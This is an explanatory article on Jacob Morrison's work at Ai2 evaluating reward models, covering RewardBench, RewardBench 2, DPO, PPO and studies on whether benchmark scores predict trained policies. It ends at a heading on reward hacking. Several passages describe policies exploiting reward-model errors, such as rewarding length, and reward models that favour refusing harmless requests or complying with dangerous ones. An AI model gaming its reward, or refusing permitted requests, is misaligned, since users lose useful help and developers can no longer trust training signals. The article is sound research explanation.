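# Jacob Morrison on evaluating reward models and open post-training at Ai2

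## Who is Jacob Morrison, and what does a reward model do?

Jacob Morrison researches language models at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, and at the University of Washington. He works on post-training, the training that turns a pretrained language model, which can only continue a text, into a usable assistant. He co-wrote RewardBench (2024) and RewardBench 2 (2025), which test reward models. A reward model gives numerical scores to a language model's answers during training. Morrison was also a core contributor to Tülu 3 (2024), a post-training recipe that Ai2 released with its data and code.

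### Career and authorship

Morrison earned a bachelor's degree in computer science in 2017 and a master's in computational linguistics in 2022, both at the University of Washington, according to his entry in The Org, a directory of company staff. According to his homepage, he spent a few years as a software engineer at Tableau and Google. He also worked on platform health at Twitter, and on program synthesis (software that writes code) at Google Labs and at X, the "moonshot factory" of Google's parent company (unrelated to Twitter). He joined Ai2 in January 2023, according to The Org. The newest entry on his homepage is from March 2024, when he was a predoctoral researcher at Ai2. His papers from April and May 2026 list both the University of Washington and Ai2 as his affiliations, without a job title.

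Before working on reward models, Morrison helped test other automatic scores. He co-wrote *Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2022), in which people graded image captions against a rubric. Captions written by humans scored substantially higher than machine-written ones, but most automatic metrics ranked them the other way round. In a companion paper, *Bidimensional Leaderboards*, the same group ranked metrics by their correlation with human judgment and found that most overrated machine text. A reward model is an automatic score of this kind, but developers use it to train a language model.

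Author lists give a rough measure of his part in the later work. In machine learning the first author has usually done the largest share, and the last names are usually those of senior supervisors. dblp's *Jacob Morrison*, his page in a bibliography of computer science, has him third of 12 authors on RewardBench, fourth of seven on RewardBench 2 and second of 23 on Tülu 3. Nathan Lambert, who has since announced his departure from the institute in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, was first author of RewardBench and Tülu 3, and Saumya Malik of RewardBench 2. Morrison was evidently a substantial contributor to these projects, but an outsider cannot assign any particular idea or result in them to him. The nearest thing to a statement of his own on reward models is Ai2's *RewardBench*, the launch post of March 2024, which he wrote with Valentina Pyatkin, LJ Miranda and Lambert. (The dblp page also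 includes a 2023 tool for genome-sequencing data. It is probably a namesake's, since nothing in Morrison's account of his career touches on genomics.)

The papers he led are mostly about the resources post-training takes. In *Merge to Learn*, Morrison, Smith and colleagues (2024) trained models on new skills separately and then combined their weights with those of a general model. For scientific literature, safety and coding, this often worked about as well as retraining on everything and took much less compute. In *model merging*, a newsletter post for a wider audience, Lambert and Morrison offer an intuition for why averaging weights works, which is that models finetuned from a similar starting point tend to end up close together, in a region where the points between them are also good models.

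That intuition also predicts when merging should fail. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) averaged models that had diverged through heavy training on different domains. The merged model scored 6.5 overall on benchmarks, compared with 31.3 for the starting model. When they kept the separately trained parts as distinct "experts", with a small router to choose among them for each token (a word or piece of a word), the score rose to 49.1. Full retraining scored slightly higher, at 50.5, and the combined model's chat score fell from 48.9 to 38.7.

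A month later, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) published *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, which reports the energy used to build Ai2's Olmo 3 models. Failed runs, experiments and other development work took up 82.2% of the computing time, not counting the generation of training data. Counting only the final training runs would have understated the impact about fivefold.

Morrison has also worked on policy. He writes on his homepage that he started Ai2's public policy efforts, and he was still leading them when he last updated the page. In 2023 he sat on the group that advised Seattle on rules for city employees' use of generative AI. In a joint statement that the City of Seattle (2023) published with the policy, he and his Ai2 colleague Nicole DeCario said they hoped it would offer "a blueprint for other municipalities around the country". He writes about law with David Atkinson. In 2024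 they published *A Legal Risk Taxonomy for Generative Artificial Intelligence* and *Unsettled Law*, which covers questions that existing law leaves open. In 2025 they and Jena D. Hwang published *Intentionally Unintentional*, on generative AI and the First Amendment, the US Constitution's guarantee of free speech.

### From preferences to a score

Post-training commonly begins with supervised finetuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Imitation is limited because people have to write the examples, and for many requests they find it easier to recognize the better of two answers than to write a good one. Writing a formula for a good answer is harder still. Developers therefore collect preference data.

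*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), the RewardBench paper, describes the usual procedure. Labelers see a prompt and, usually, two answers. They pick the one they prefer or mark on a scale how strongly they prefer it. Some projects ask them to rank four or more answers at a time. Each judgment becomes a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer.

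The reward model is typically a copy of the language model with a new final layer, which outputs a single number in place of probabilities for the next word. Write r(x, y) for the number it gives to answer y on prompt x. The data contain no correct values for r, only comparisons, so training needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It puts the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B at

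p(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Dividing through by exp(r(A)) turns this into 1 / [1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))], so the probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. Training then adjusts the reward model to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing, over all the pairs, the average of

loss = log[1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen))]

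The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labelers' choice. Suppose the chosen answer scores 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0. The gap is 1.0, so the preference probability is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the labelers had preferred the other answer, the probability of their choice would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Training pushes the two scores apart with a strength equal to one minus the probability of the labelers' choice, which is 0.27 when the model ranked the answers correctly and 0.73 when it didn't. Training therefore adjusts the scores most for pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly.

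A score of 2.0 means nothing by itself, because the loss depends only on the gap between two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same probability and loss as scores of 2.0 and 1.0, so a reward model can rank answers to one prompt even if its scores aren't comparable across prompts. The gap can be hard to learn when labelers disagree. If six in ten prefer answer A, the loss is lowest when A scores only 0.41 higher, and the model has to learn that small difference from conflicting votes. Such disagreement is common, and Lambert and colleagues note that it limits accuracy on the older preference test sets to between 60% and 70%.

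### From a score to a trained model

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which requires no further training of the language model. The language model generates N answers to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Every request therefore requires generating N answers instead of one.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the language model itself, which researchers in this setting call the policy. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy's weights so that answers with better-than-expected scores become more probable. PPO restrains how far a single update moves the policy. Developers usually also charge the policy for drifting away from a frozen copy of the model it started as, the reference model.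 What the policy learns to maximize, on average over its own answers, is then

r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to answer y on prompt x, π_ref(y|x) is the reference model's probability for the same answer, and β sets the price of drift.

The loop takes a lot of computation because the policy has to write out every answer before anything can score it. Morrison and colleagues measured the energy used by a close relative of RLHF, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3, generating answers used 87% of the energy in the post-training stages specific to that version.

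Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without both the loop and the separate reward model. It rests on a piece of algebra. For any reward r, the policy that maximizes the expression above is π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. Solving for r gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

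Read this way, the equation assigns any policy the reward for which it would be optimal. This is the DPO implicit reward. The term with Z(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when two answers are compared, leaving β times the log ratio of policy to reference probabilities for each answer. DPO uses these implicit rewards in the Bradley-Terry loss in place of a reward model's scores and trains the policy directly on the preference pairs.

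At the start, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both log ratios are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the implicit rewards with β = 0.1 are 0.07 and −0.07 (leaving out the shared term). The preference probability rises from 0.50 to 0.53, and the loss falls to 0.63.

A model trained with DPO can therefore also serve as a reward model, provided its reference model is available. According to Ai2's launch post, this makes most aligned models usable as reward models. RewardBench covers both DPO models and purpose-built reward models.

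### Why errors in the score matter

RLHF trains the policy on the reward model's scores, not on the labelers' judgments themselves. The policy therefore moves towards whatever answers the reward model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake.

Length is a well-known case. Lambert and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Singhal and co-authors, who found a strong correlation between the length of an answer and its reward. If labelers tend to prefer longer answers because these are usually more thorough, a reward model trained on their choices may learn to reward length itself. This mistake does little damage on a fixed collection of answers, since the longer ones are mostly better. But a policy in training produces new answers, and it can raise its score by making them longer without making them more thorough. The penalty for drift slows this down, but it applies to good changes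 as much as to bad ones.

Selection alone can have the same effect. Suppose one answer in fifty has a flaw that the reward model scores so highly that a flawed answer always beats a sound one. A user who takes a single answer will get the flaw 2% of the time. With best-of-16 sampling the chance is 1 − 0.98¹⁶, about 28%, and with 64 samples it is about 73%. A larger N helps only if the answers the reward model ranks highest are good, and average accuracy over ordinary pairs is weak evidence of that.

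DPO trains the policy directly on preference data, without a separate reward model, so mistakes in the data pass straight into the policy. When developers use a separate reward model, they can at least test it before training a policy against it. When Morrison and his co-authors launched RewardBench in March 2024, they wrote that few systematic evaluations of reward models existed.

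## How did RewardBench test reward models, and what did it find?

In March 2024 researchers tested policies heavily but barely tested reward models. Morrison and his three co-authors wrote in Ai2's launch post that this gap mattered because a reward model learns people's preferences, which training then applies to the language model. Lambert was blunter in *Evaluations*, from his newsletter Interconnects, calling reward models "the fulcrum point of good RLHF" and "almost nonexistent in the open".

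Developers who did test a reward model usually measured how often it agreed with the labels in older preference datasets, such as Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers. Annotators disagree so often that accuracy on these datasets tops out at 60% to 70%, which makes close scores hard to compare. If 65% of the labels matched the majority's view, a reward model that always predicted that view would score only 65%. Another that scored 63% might be nearly as good, or might just favor longer answers. Newer datasets such as UltraFeedback and Nectar had no test set.

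### Pairs with a checkable difference

Morrison and his co-authors therefore looked for pairs in which one answer is better for a verifiable reason, such as a bug or a false statement in the other answer. A good reward model should pick the better answer in such pairs 100% of the time. RewardBench has 2,985 prompts in four sections, and each prompt has one chosen and one rejected answer.

| Section | Prompts | Typical chosen answer | Typical rejected answer |
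|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | Written by a strong model | Written by a much weaker model |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Follows the instruction | Reads well but answers a slightly different instruction |
| Safety | 740 | Refuses a harmful request, or helps with a harmless one that sounds harmful | Does the opposite |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct code or mathematics | Contains a bug or an error |

The team also tried to prevent reward models from identifying the better answer by its length. In 95 of the Chat pairs, for example, the chosen answers come from a model whose answers average 1,790 characters, and the rejected ones come from a weaker model whose answers average 1,774. More than ten reward models still scored above 90% on these pairs, so they could recognize the better answer without relying on length.

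Most of the material came from existing tests, and team members checked the pairs by hand. Lambert and colleagues told the checkers not to drop pairs just for being hard, which would make the test artificially easy. The checking was imperfect. One accepted pair, which the paper prints as an example, has a prompt asking how often certain words occur in a passage about the Amazon. The passage contains "Amazon" seven times, but the chosen answer counts two uses and the rejected answer counts one. The chosen answer is closer, and it sorts its counts as the prompt requires. In another 37 pairs, the answers differ mostly in style, and the checkers accepted the existing ranking if there was some reason for it.

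The reward model scores each answer separately and wins the pair if the chosen answer gets the higher score. Guessing would win 50% of the time. A section's score is its percentage of wins, except that Reasoning weights code and mathematics equally despite their different numbers of prompts. RewardBench also includes four older preference test sets as a fifth section, which gets half weight because their labels are noisy and their tasks poorly defined.

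Tulu-2-DPO-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model that Ai2 had trained with DPO, scored 97.5 on Chat, 60.5 on Chat Hard, 83.9 on Safety, 74.1 on Reasoning and 52.8 on the older sets. Its total is

(97.5 + 60.5 + 83.9 + 74.1 + 0.5 × 52.8) / 4.5 = 76.1

Without the older sets it would be 79.0. Some models have no result on those sets, so their totals average only the four main sections. Small differences in rank can therefore come from how the total was calculated.

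### Results as of June 2024

The launch post covered just over 30 models. By June the team had tested more than 80, and ArmoRM-Llama3-8B had the highest total, 89.0. This purpose-built reward model has 8 billion parameters, but it scored almost 13 points higher than the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model. Totals rose with size within the Tulu 2 family, from 71.7 at 7 billion parameters to 76.1 at 70 billion, but three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 showed no such trend. ArmoRM also scored slightly higher than Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had the best total, 88.1, among general language models prompted to act as judges.

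Many models scored above 95% on Chat, but their scores differed much more on Chat Hard. Starling-RM-34B scored 96.9% on Chat and 57.2% on Chat Hard, and the smaller Starling-RM-7B fell from 98.0% to about 46%, which is worse than guessing. In the largest group of Chat Hard questions, which has 134 pairs, the rejected answer responds well to a closely related instruction. Both Starling models picked the right answer in only 31.3% of these pairs. Guessing on that many pairs would nearly always give between 41% and 59%, so chance doesn't explain the low scores, and the two models consistently preferred polished answers to the wrong question.

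In the Safety section, some models scored refusals higher when the request was harmful and helpful answers higher when it only sounded harmful. Others scored refusals higher almost regardless of the request, and a third group almost always scored compliance higher. The table gives the percentage of pairs each model got right.

| Model | Pattern | Dangerous requests, should refuse | Harmless requests with alarming words, should help |
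|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Balanced | 93.0 | 87.2 |
| Tulu-2-DPO-70B | Balanced | 82.0 | 90.4 |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | Refuses too much | 93.0 | 41.6 |
| UltraRM-13B | Complies too much | 18.0 | 94.8 |

A single safety average would hide this. Training a policy against UltraRM would reward it for answering dangerous requests, while training it on the Qwen model's scores would reward it for refusing innocent questions. Small choices about data can move a model from one pattern towards another. Zephyr-7B-alpha and Zephyr-7B-beta differ only in how their developers filtered the preference data, yet alpha scored 74.3 on Safety and beta scored 61.0. Lambert and colleagues attribute the difference to removing refusals from the data.

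DPO models, whose implicit rewards let them serve as reward models, did well on the new pairs but badly on the older sets. The nine DPO models in the June top 20 scored between 48% and 56% on the older sets, close to guessing, while the leading purpose-built models scored between 71% and 75%. Some purpose-built models had been trained on data from the same collections as the older sets, but the Starling models had not and still did well. Lambert and colleagues did not settle what caused the gap.

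RewardBench also tested DPO models without their reference models. The score is then just the probability of the answer under the policy, which penalizes long answers because every extra token lowers it. Across 14 DPO models, average scores fell by 4.5 to 18.0 points. Safety scores fell most, by 48.7 points for one model, while Reasoning scores barely changed or improved. Using a similar but incorrect reference model was worse than having none, and reduced performance to about the level of guessing. This is a practical problem because some developers, including Qwen's, don't document which reference model they used. The Qwen chat models' Chat scores rose by 25 to 36 points without a reference model, which may mean that the testers had the wrong one.

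### Whose values does a reward model hold?

Besides quality control, Morrison and his co-authors studied reward models because of their role in transmitting human values. Labelers' choices express what they value, and the paper calls the reward model "the primary artifact" through which such preferences or values reach the final policy. It concludes that researchers should ask *whose* values these are. That depends partly on decisions developers make before training. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists several, including whether annotators should represent the wider population and whether to preserve their disagreements or average them out.

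RewardBench's accuracy figures are a weak guide to the values a reward model reflects, because the benchmark leaves out pairs on which people disagree. A preference for working code over buggy code reveals little about values, since everyone shares it. Values show up where informed people would choose differently, and such pairs are common. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024), which shares a co-author, Pyatkin, with RewardBench, examined two preference datasets with several annotators per pair. Annotators diverged on 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. More than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt, which the researchers attributed to individual taste rather than mistakes.

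A reward model can also be accurate on clear cases but fail to identify unclear ones. Zhang and colleagues tested a Skywork model that ranked third on RewardBench in January 2025. When annotators agreed on which answer was better, the model gave the answer it scored higher an average 84% chance of being preferred. When most annotators called the pair a tie, the average was still 76%. RLHF would then train the policy firmly towards one answer even though people had no preference.

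Safety is the exception within RewardBench because whether to refuse or help is a value judgment, and the benchmark's makers decided which answer counts as correct. One prompt is a request for help describing an assassination in a novel, and the chosen answer gives writing advice. Most people would probably agree with that choice, though a company building a chatbot for children might not. A high Safety score therefore shows that a reward model's choices match a particular refusal policy, but not whether that policy is good.

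Later studies measured the values of leaderboard models more directly. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested ten high-ranking models with the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model scored every token in its vocabulary, between about 128,000 and 256,000 in total, as the answer. The token rankings differed markedly, even between models from the same developer, so developers can't treat high-scoring reward models as interchangeable. Some models also gave very low scores to words for identity groups, such as "Jews" and "Black people". The researchers suggest this may be a side effect of training against harmful text, in which such words often appear.

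A follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), traced part of the variation to the pretrained model underneath. It compared reward models built on Meta's Llama with others built on Google's Gemma. When one developer trained a reward model on each with the same preference data, the Gemma version scored variants of "Love" highest and the Llama version scored variants of "Freedom" highest. Across 54 wordings of the question, Llama-based models leaned towards words about individual achievement and Gemma-based ones towards words about relationships, although they performed similarly on RewardBench.

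The same team also trained its own reward models on both bases with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. Offsetting it seemed to require around 100,000 pairs or more, and even then a third base model, Qwen, still differed from the other two. One-word answers give limited evidence about values, and the team looked closely at only two dimensions. Still, the result complicates Morrison and his co-authors' argument. Labelers' preferences do enter training through the reward model, but it also carries preferences from pretraining that no labeler expressed or developer chose.

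Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested whose opinions reward models match. Seven open reward models scored the possible answers to 493 questions from US opinion surveys, and Elle compared the results with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The models differed in how well they matched people overall, but ranking the groups by how well each model matched them tended to give a similar order. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. Describing a group in the prompt did little to bring the scores closer to that group's views. The demographic pattern may not hold for stronger models, because most of these were older and weaker. One, from the volunteer project OpenAssistant, had a RewardBench total of only 54.3 in June 2024.

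Accuracy on RewardBench therefore mostly measures how well a reward model spots errors and how closely it agrees with one refusal policy. Lambert and colleagues claimed little more than this. They described the work as a first step towards understanding values and released the scores behind the results so that others could study them. The leaderboard also gave later researchers a readily available set of reward models to examine.

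### Limits the authors admitted

Only a few subsets of RewardBench contain human preference data. The team assembled most pairs semi-automatically, for instance by matching a strong model's answer with a weak one's, and then checked them. A high score therefore shows that a reward model agrees with the researchers' checks, but users might rank the same answers differently.

Lambert and colleagues also warned that the format of some pairs, especially in Reasoning, might contain spurious cues, and their results suggest that it does. In the mathematics pairs, the chosen answer is a reference solution and the rejected one comes from a version of GPT-4, so the two can differ in style as well as correctness. Three reward models picked the correct solution only 4.3%, 8.7% and 10.7% of the time, while random guessing would score about 50%. These models consistently preferred the GPT-4 answers, most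 likely because of their style. A model that preferred the style of the reference solutions could score above 90% without checking the mathematics.

Contamination was another worry, because the Chat sections draw on two popular public tests, AlpacaEval and MT Bench, and some developers may have trained on them. Lambert later acknowledged in Interconnects' *rlhf roundup 2024* that there were "definitely bugs" in the dataset. Most of the leading models had scored between 60% and 70% at launch, but by then the top models had passed 90%. He wrote that the benchmark already needed a second version.

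Developers want a reward model that produces a better policy. RewardBench's largest gap was that, in June 2024, Lambert and colleagues had no evidence that a higher score predicted one. They called establishing that link "a crucial next step" and had begun experiments with best-of-N sampling and PPO.

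## What did RewardBench 2 change, and does a high score predict a better trained model?

The first RewardBench left open whether reward models with higher scores train better policies. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder benchmark and compared its scores with results from best-of-N sampling and PPO. The scores predicted best-of-N results well. For PPO, the scores could be used to identify bad reward models but not to rank the decent ones. The three highest-scoring reward models improved the policy much less than some lower-scoring ones did.

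### Unseen prompts and four answers

The team took about 70% of RewardBench 2's prompts from unreleased conversations in WildChat, a collection of real exchanges between people and chatbots. They did this to avoid the first benchmark's contamination problem and to keep the new one independent of the tests whose results it should predict. They also checked the prompts against 20 widely used tests and found no overlap.

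In most domains, each prompt has one correct answer and three incorrect ones, and the reward model has to score the correct one highest. Random guessing succeeds 25% of the time instead of 50%, which leaves a wider range of scores above chance. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains, and the overall score is the unweighted average of the domain scores. The last column shows results for QRM-Gemma-2-27B, the best purpose-built reward model in the 2025 release, which scored 76.7 overall.

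| Domain | Prompts | What the correct answer does | QRM-Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Avoids false statements | 78.5 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys a constraint such as "Answer without the letter u" | 37.2 |
| Math | 183 | Reaches the right result | 69.9 |
| Safety | 450 | Refuses or complies as the rubric requires | 95.8 |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the question actually asked | 95.4 |
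| Ties | 102 | Is one of several equally good answers | 83.2 |

The team labeled the answers differently in each domain. In precise instruction following, programs checked the constraints, and all four answers to a prompt came from the same language model. Otherwise a reward model would have to choose between a poor answer that obeys the constraint and a good one that breaks it, when it isn't obvious which is better. In Math, the team checked every item by hand. In Factuality, two language models labeled the answers, and the team dropped the roughly 30% of items on which the models disagreed. Any error that both models missed is still in the test.

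The answers came from 20 language models in all, partly because reward models tend to rank text from their own base model higher. Malik and colleagues found this when they had reward models rank eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. Reward models built on Llama, for example, ranked Llama's answers higher than other reward models did. The effect was small, but it appeared regardless of which preference data the reward models were trained on. A benchmark with answers from only one model family would have given that family's reward models an advantage or a handicap.

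Ties is the most unusual domain. "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers, and a good reward model should score all of them above any wrong answer and close to one another. The domain's score combines two checks, whether every correct answer beats every wrong one and whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. Suppose a reward model scores the seven colors between 2.0 and 2.4 and the best wrong answer, "brown", 1.0. It passes both checks, because the gap is 1.0 and the spread is 0.4. Another reward model might score the colors from 2.0 for "indigo" to 5.0 for "red", and "brown" 1.5. It passes the first check but fails the second, because the spread of 3.0 is larger than the gap of 0.5. A policy trained on its scores would gain six times as much reward from switching from "indigo" to "red" as from correcting "brown" to "indigo".

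### Lower scores and signs of overfitting

Leading models on the first RewardBench scored 20 or more points lower on RewardBench 2. Some of that drop comes from the format, which compares four answers instead of two. A reward model that picks the right answer in 90% of pairs would rank it above three wrong answers only 73% of the time (0.9³) if its mistakes were independent. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested models on a pairwise version of RewardBench 2, and most scored around 90%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.1 on the pairs, while a preview version had scored 67.7 with four answers, although the two teams used different prompts.

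The top score in the 2025 release was 77.2, from a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a judge. In the version of the paper published at the ICLR conference in 2026, the top score is 84.1, from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a purpose-built reward model with 8 billion parameters. Scores on the pairwise version of the benchmark have less room to rise, since leading general models from 2025 already score between 90 and 93 on it.

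Malik and colleagues also looked for overfitting to the first RewardBench. They trained 120 reward models, whose scores on the two benchmarks agreed more closely than those of other developers' models. They suggest that this may reflect "metric capture", meaning that other developers had tuned their models to the first benchmark. The evidence is indirect, and the other developers' models also vary more in their data and training methods, which could weaken the agreement without any tuning.

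### Best-of-N sampling

In the first validation experiment, Malik and colleagues used Tülu 3 8B SFT, an Ai2 model with no post-training beyond supervised finetuning, to generate 16 answers to each prompt from seven public tests. The tests covered mathematics, coding, instruction following, factual recall, general reasoning and chat. Each of 113 reward models then scored the answers, and the researchers graded the top-scoring answer to each prompt as if it were the language model's only one.

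The average grade correlated with the RewardBench 2 score at 0.87. Factuality was the most predictive domain, and the Math domain predicted mathematics and coding results especially well. Focus and Ties were less predictive, perhaps because none of the seven tests directly measures those skills.

The 0.87 figure comes from a fairly weak language model, which had a lot to gain from selecting among its 16 answers. The team also tried stronger models, but more of their answers were correct, so the choice of reward model made less difference and the results were too noisy to use. The figure is therefore weaker evidence for a developer applying best-of-N sampling to a much stronger model.

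### PPO and the reward model's lineage

The second experiment tested RLHF. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train Tülu 3 8B SFT against 17 of their own reward models, and averaged each resulting policy's scores over nine tests. Tülu 3 8B SFT averaged 54.1 before this training, compared with 60.3 for Tülu 3 8B DPO, which Ai2 had trained from the same model.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-N result | Policy after PPO |
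|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on a Tülu 3 model, with Tülu preference data | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, with labels deliberately flipped | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built on a Tülu 3 model, without Tülu preference data | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

Among the nine reward models in the first row, the benchmark score made no visible difference to how well the trained policy performed. The best policy scored 60.7 and came from a reward model that scored 55.5, while the highest-scoring reward model in the group produced a policy that scored 59.8. The benchmark did identify the three sabotaged reward models, so it can be used to screen out bad ones. The best PPO run beat DPO by only 0.4 points, and the researchers reported the best checkpoint from each run, which slightly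 inflates PPO's results.

The Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores of the 17 and were the best at picking answers in best-of-N sampling, yet they trained the policy badly. The cleanest comparison is between two reward models trained on the same data with the same learning rate and number of epochs. The one built on Tülu 3 8B SFT scored 68.0 on RewardBench 2 and raised the policy's score to 60.4. The one built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.6 but left the policy at 54.5, about where it started. A reward model with flipped labels, which scored 22.1 on the benchmark, resulted in a nearly identical policy score of 54.2.

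Malik and colleagues attribute this to lineage and say that, for RLHF, the reward model should come from the same line of models as the policy. Sharing a pretrained model isn't enough. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tülu 3 8B SFT both descend from Llama 3.1 8B, but Meta post-trained the first and Ai2 the second. Reward models built on a Tülu 3 model that had been trained further after SFT worked well. The reward model's training prompts also mattered, as the last row of the table shows, but less than lineage did.

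The lineage finding is based on three reward models and one policy. The gap remained when Malik and colleagues repeated the runs with a weaker penalty for drift, but they tested only reward models that split text into tokens the same way as the policy, because PPO is harder to set up otherwise. The three Llama-based reward models also scored between 88.6 and 89.3 on the first RewardBench, higher than any of the nine that trained good policies, so the problem isn't specific to RewardBench 2.

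### Why accuracy isn't enough

Other researchers had already questioned accuracy as a measure of reward models. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels. Each took a turn as the "true" reward while the other nine served as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, the researchers compared a policy trained on the substitute with one trained on the true reward, and calculated what share of the possible improvement the substitute had delivered:

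(true reward after training on the substitute − true reward at the start) / (true reward after training on the true reward − true reward at the start)

Accuracy on the first RewardBench's prompts and answers correlated with this outcome at 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.64 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, because reward models with similar accuracy often led to quite different policies. They also found accuracy predicted outcomes slightly better with five answers per prompt than with two, which supports RewardBench 2's move to four.

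Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain mathematically how an accurate reward model can fail. RLHF learns from differences between the scores of the policy's own answers. If those scores are nearly equal, the policy has little to learn from, even when the reward model ranks the answers perfectly. The relevant quantity is the reward variance, the average squared distance of the scores from their mean:

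Var = E[(r(x, y) − E[r(x, y)])²], for answers y that the policy writes to prompt x

Suppose a policy writes a good answer and a bad one equally often. A reward model that scores them 0.9 and 0.1 has a variance of 0.16, and one that scores them 0.51 and 0.49 has a variance of 0.0001. Both have perfect accuracy. Razin and colleagues proved a lower bound on the time needed for a given improvement, which scales with the variance to the power of −1/3. The second model's variance is 1,600 times smaller, so its lower bound is about 12 times higher. Multiplying every score by a constant would fix this case, but it wouldn't help a reward model that separates other answers widely and barely distinguishes the ones this policy writes.

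They then tested the theory by training a 2.8-billion-parameter model. The reward model ArmoRM stood in for true human preferences, and they made a version of it that kept every ranking but moved the scores closer together. This version was perfectly accurate, but it improved the policy more slowly than reward models that ranked only about 60% to 66% of the policy's answer pairs correctly. After one pass through the training prompts, the correlation with true improvement was 0.83 for reward variance and −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own answers. The average of variance and accuracy predicted improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, including the artificial one, so the direction is more informative than the exact values.

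Accuracy still matters in this account, because in longer runs an inaccurate reward model is more likely to send the policy in a bad direction. Best-of-N sampling uses only the ranking of the answers, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice there. This fits Malik and colleagues' results, in which accuracy predicted performance well for best-of-N sampling but poorly for PPO. The theory may also help explain the lineage finding, because a reward model can have high variance on one policy's answers and low variance on another's. When Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models, the best reward model depended on the policy.

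Even an accurate benchmark can count all of a reward model's mistakes equally when some affect training more than others. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) showed in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that an error on an answer the policy almost never writes has little effect on training. Scoring a mediocre answer too low can even help, because the policy might otherwise settle on it and take a long time to find a better one. Versions of accuracy that count only harmful errors usually predicted RLHF results better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

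Frick, Li and colleagues argued in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) that a benchmark should be checked against real training runs judged by people. They had nine popular, high-scoring reward models each choose preferred and rejected answers to 8,000 prompts. They then trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on each set with DPO and put the nine trained models on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between anonymous models. After 12,190 votes, four of the nine ranked slightly below the original Llama model, though within the margin of error.

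Among these nine, higher scores on the first RewardBench correlated with worse results. This may be due to overfitting, or to the selection of reward models that all scored highly, since small differences between top scores carry little information. Accuracy on Chatbot Arena votes predicted the outcome best, and Frick and colleagues' new benchmark reached a correlation of 0.77. A reward model's scores in its weakest categories predicted the outcome better than its average did, perhaps because a policy in training can exploit any weakness. RewardBench 2 reports a plain average, so strong Safety and Focus scores can offset a score of 37.2 in instruction following.

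The two teams disagree about what a benchmark should measure. Malik and colleagues avoided human votes because preferences are subjective, and they criticize Frick and colleagues' correctness tests for reusing prompts from the public tests whose results the benchmark is meant to predict. But Malik and colleagues validated their benchmark with automatic tests, which can't show whether people prefer the resulting policies. Frick and colleagues did measure human preferences, but only for policies trained from one base model with DPO, which may require different qualities in a reward model than PPO does.

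### Reward hacking behind similar scores

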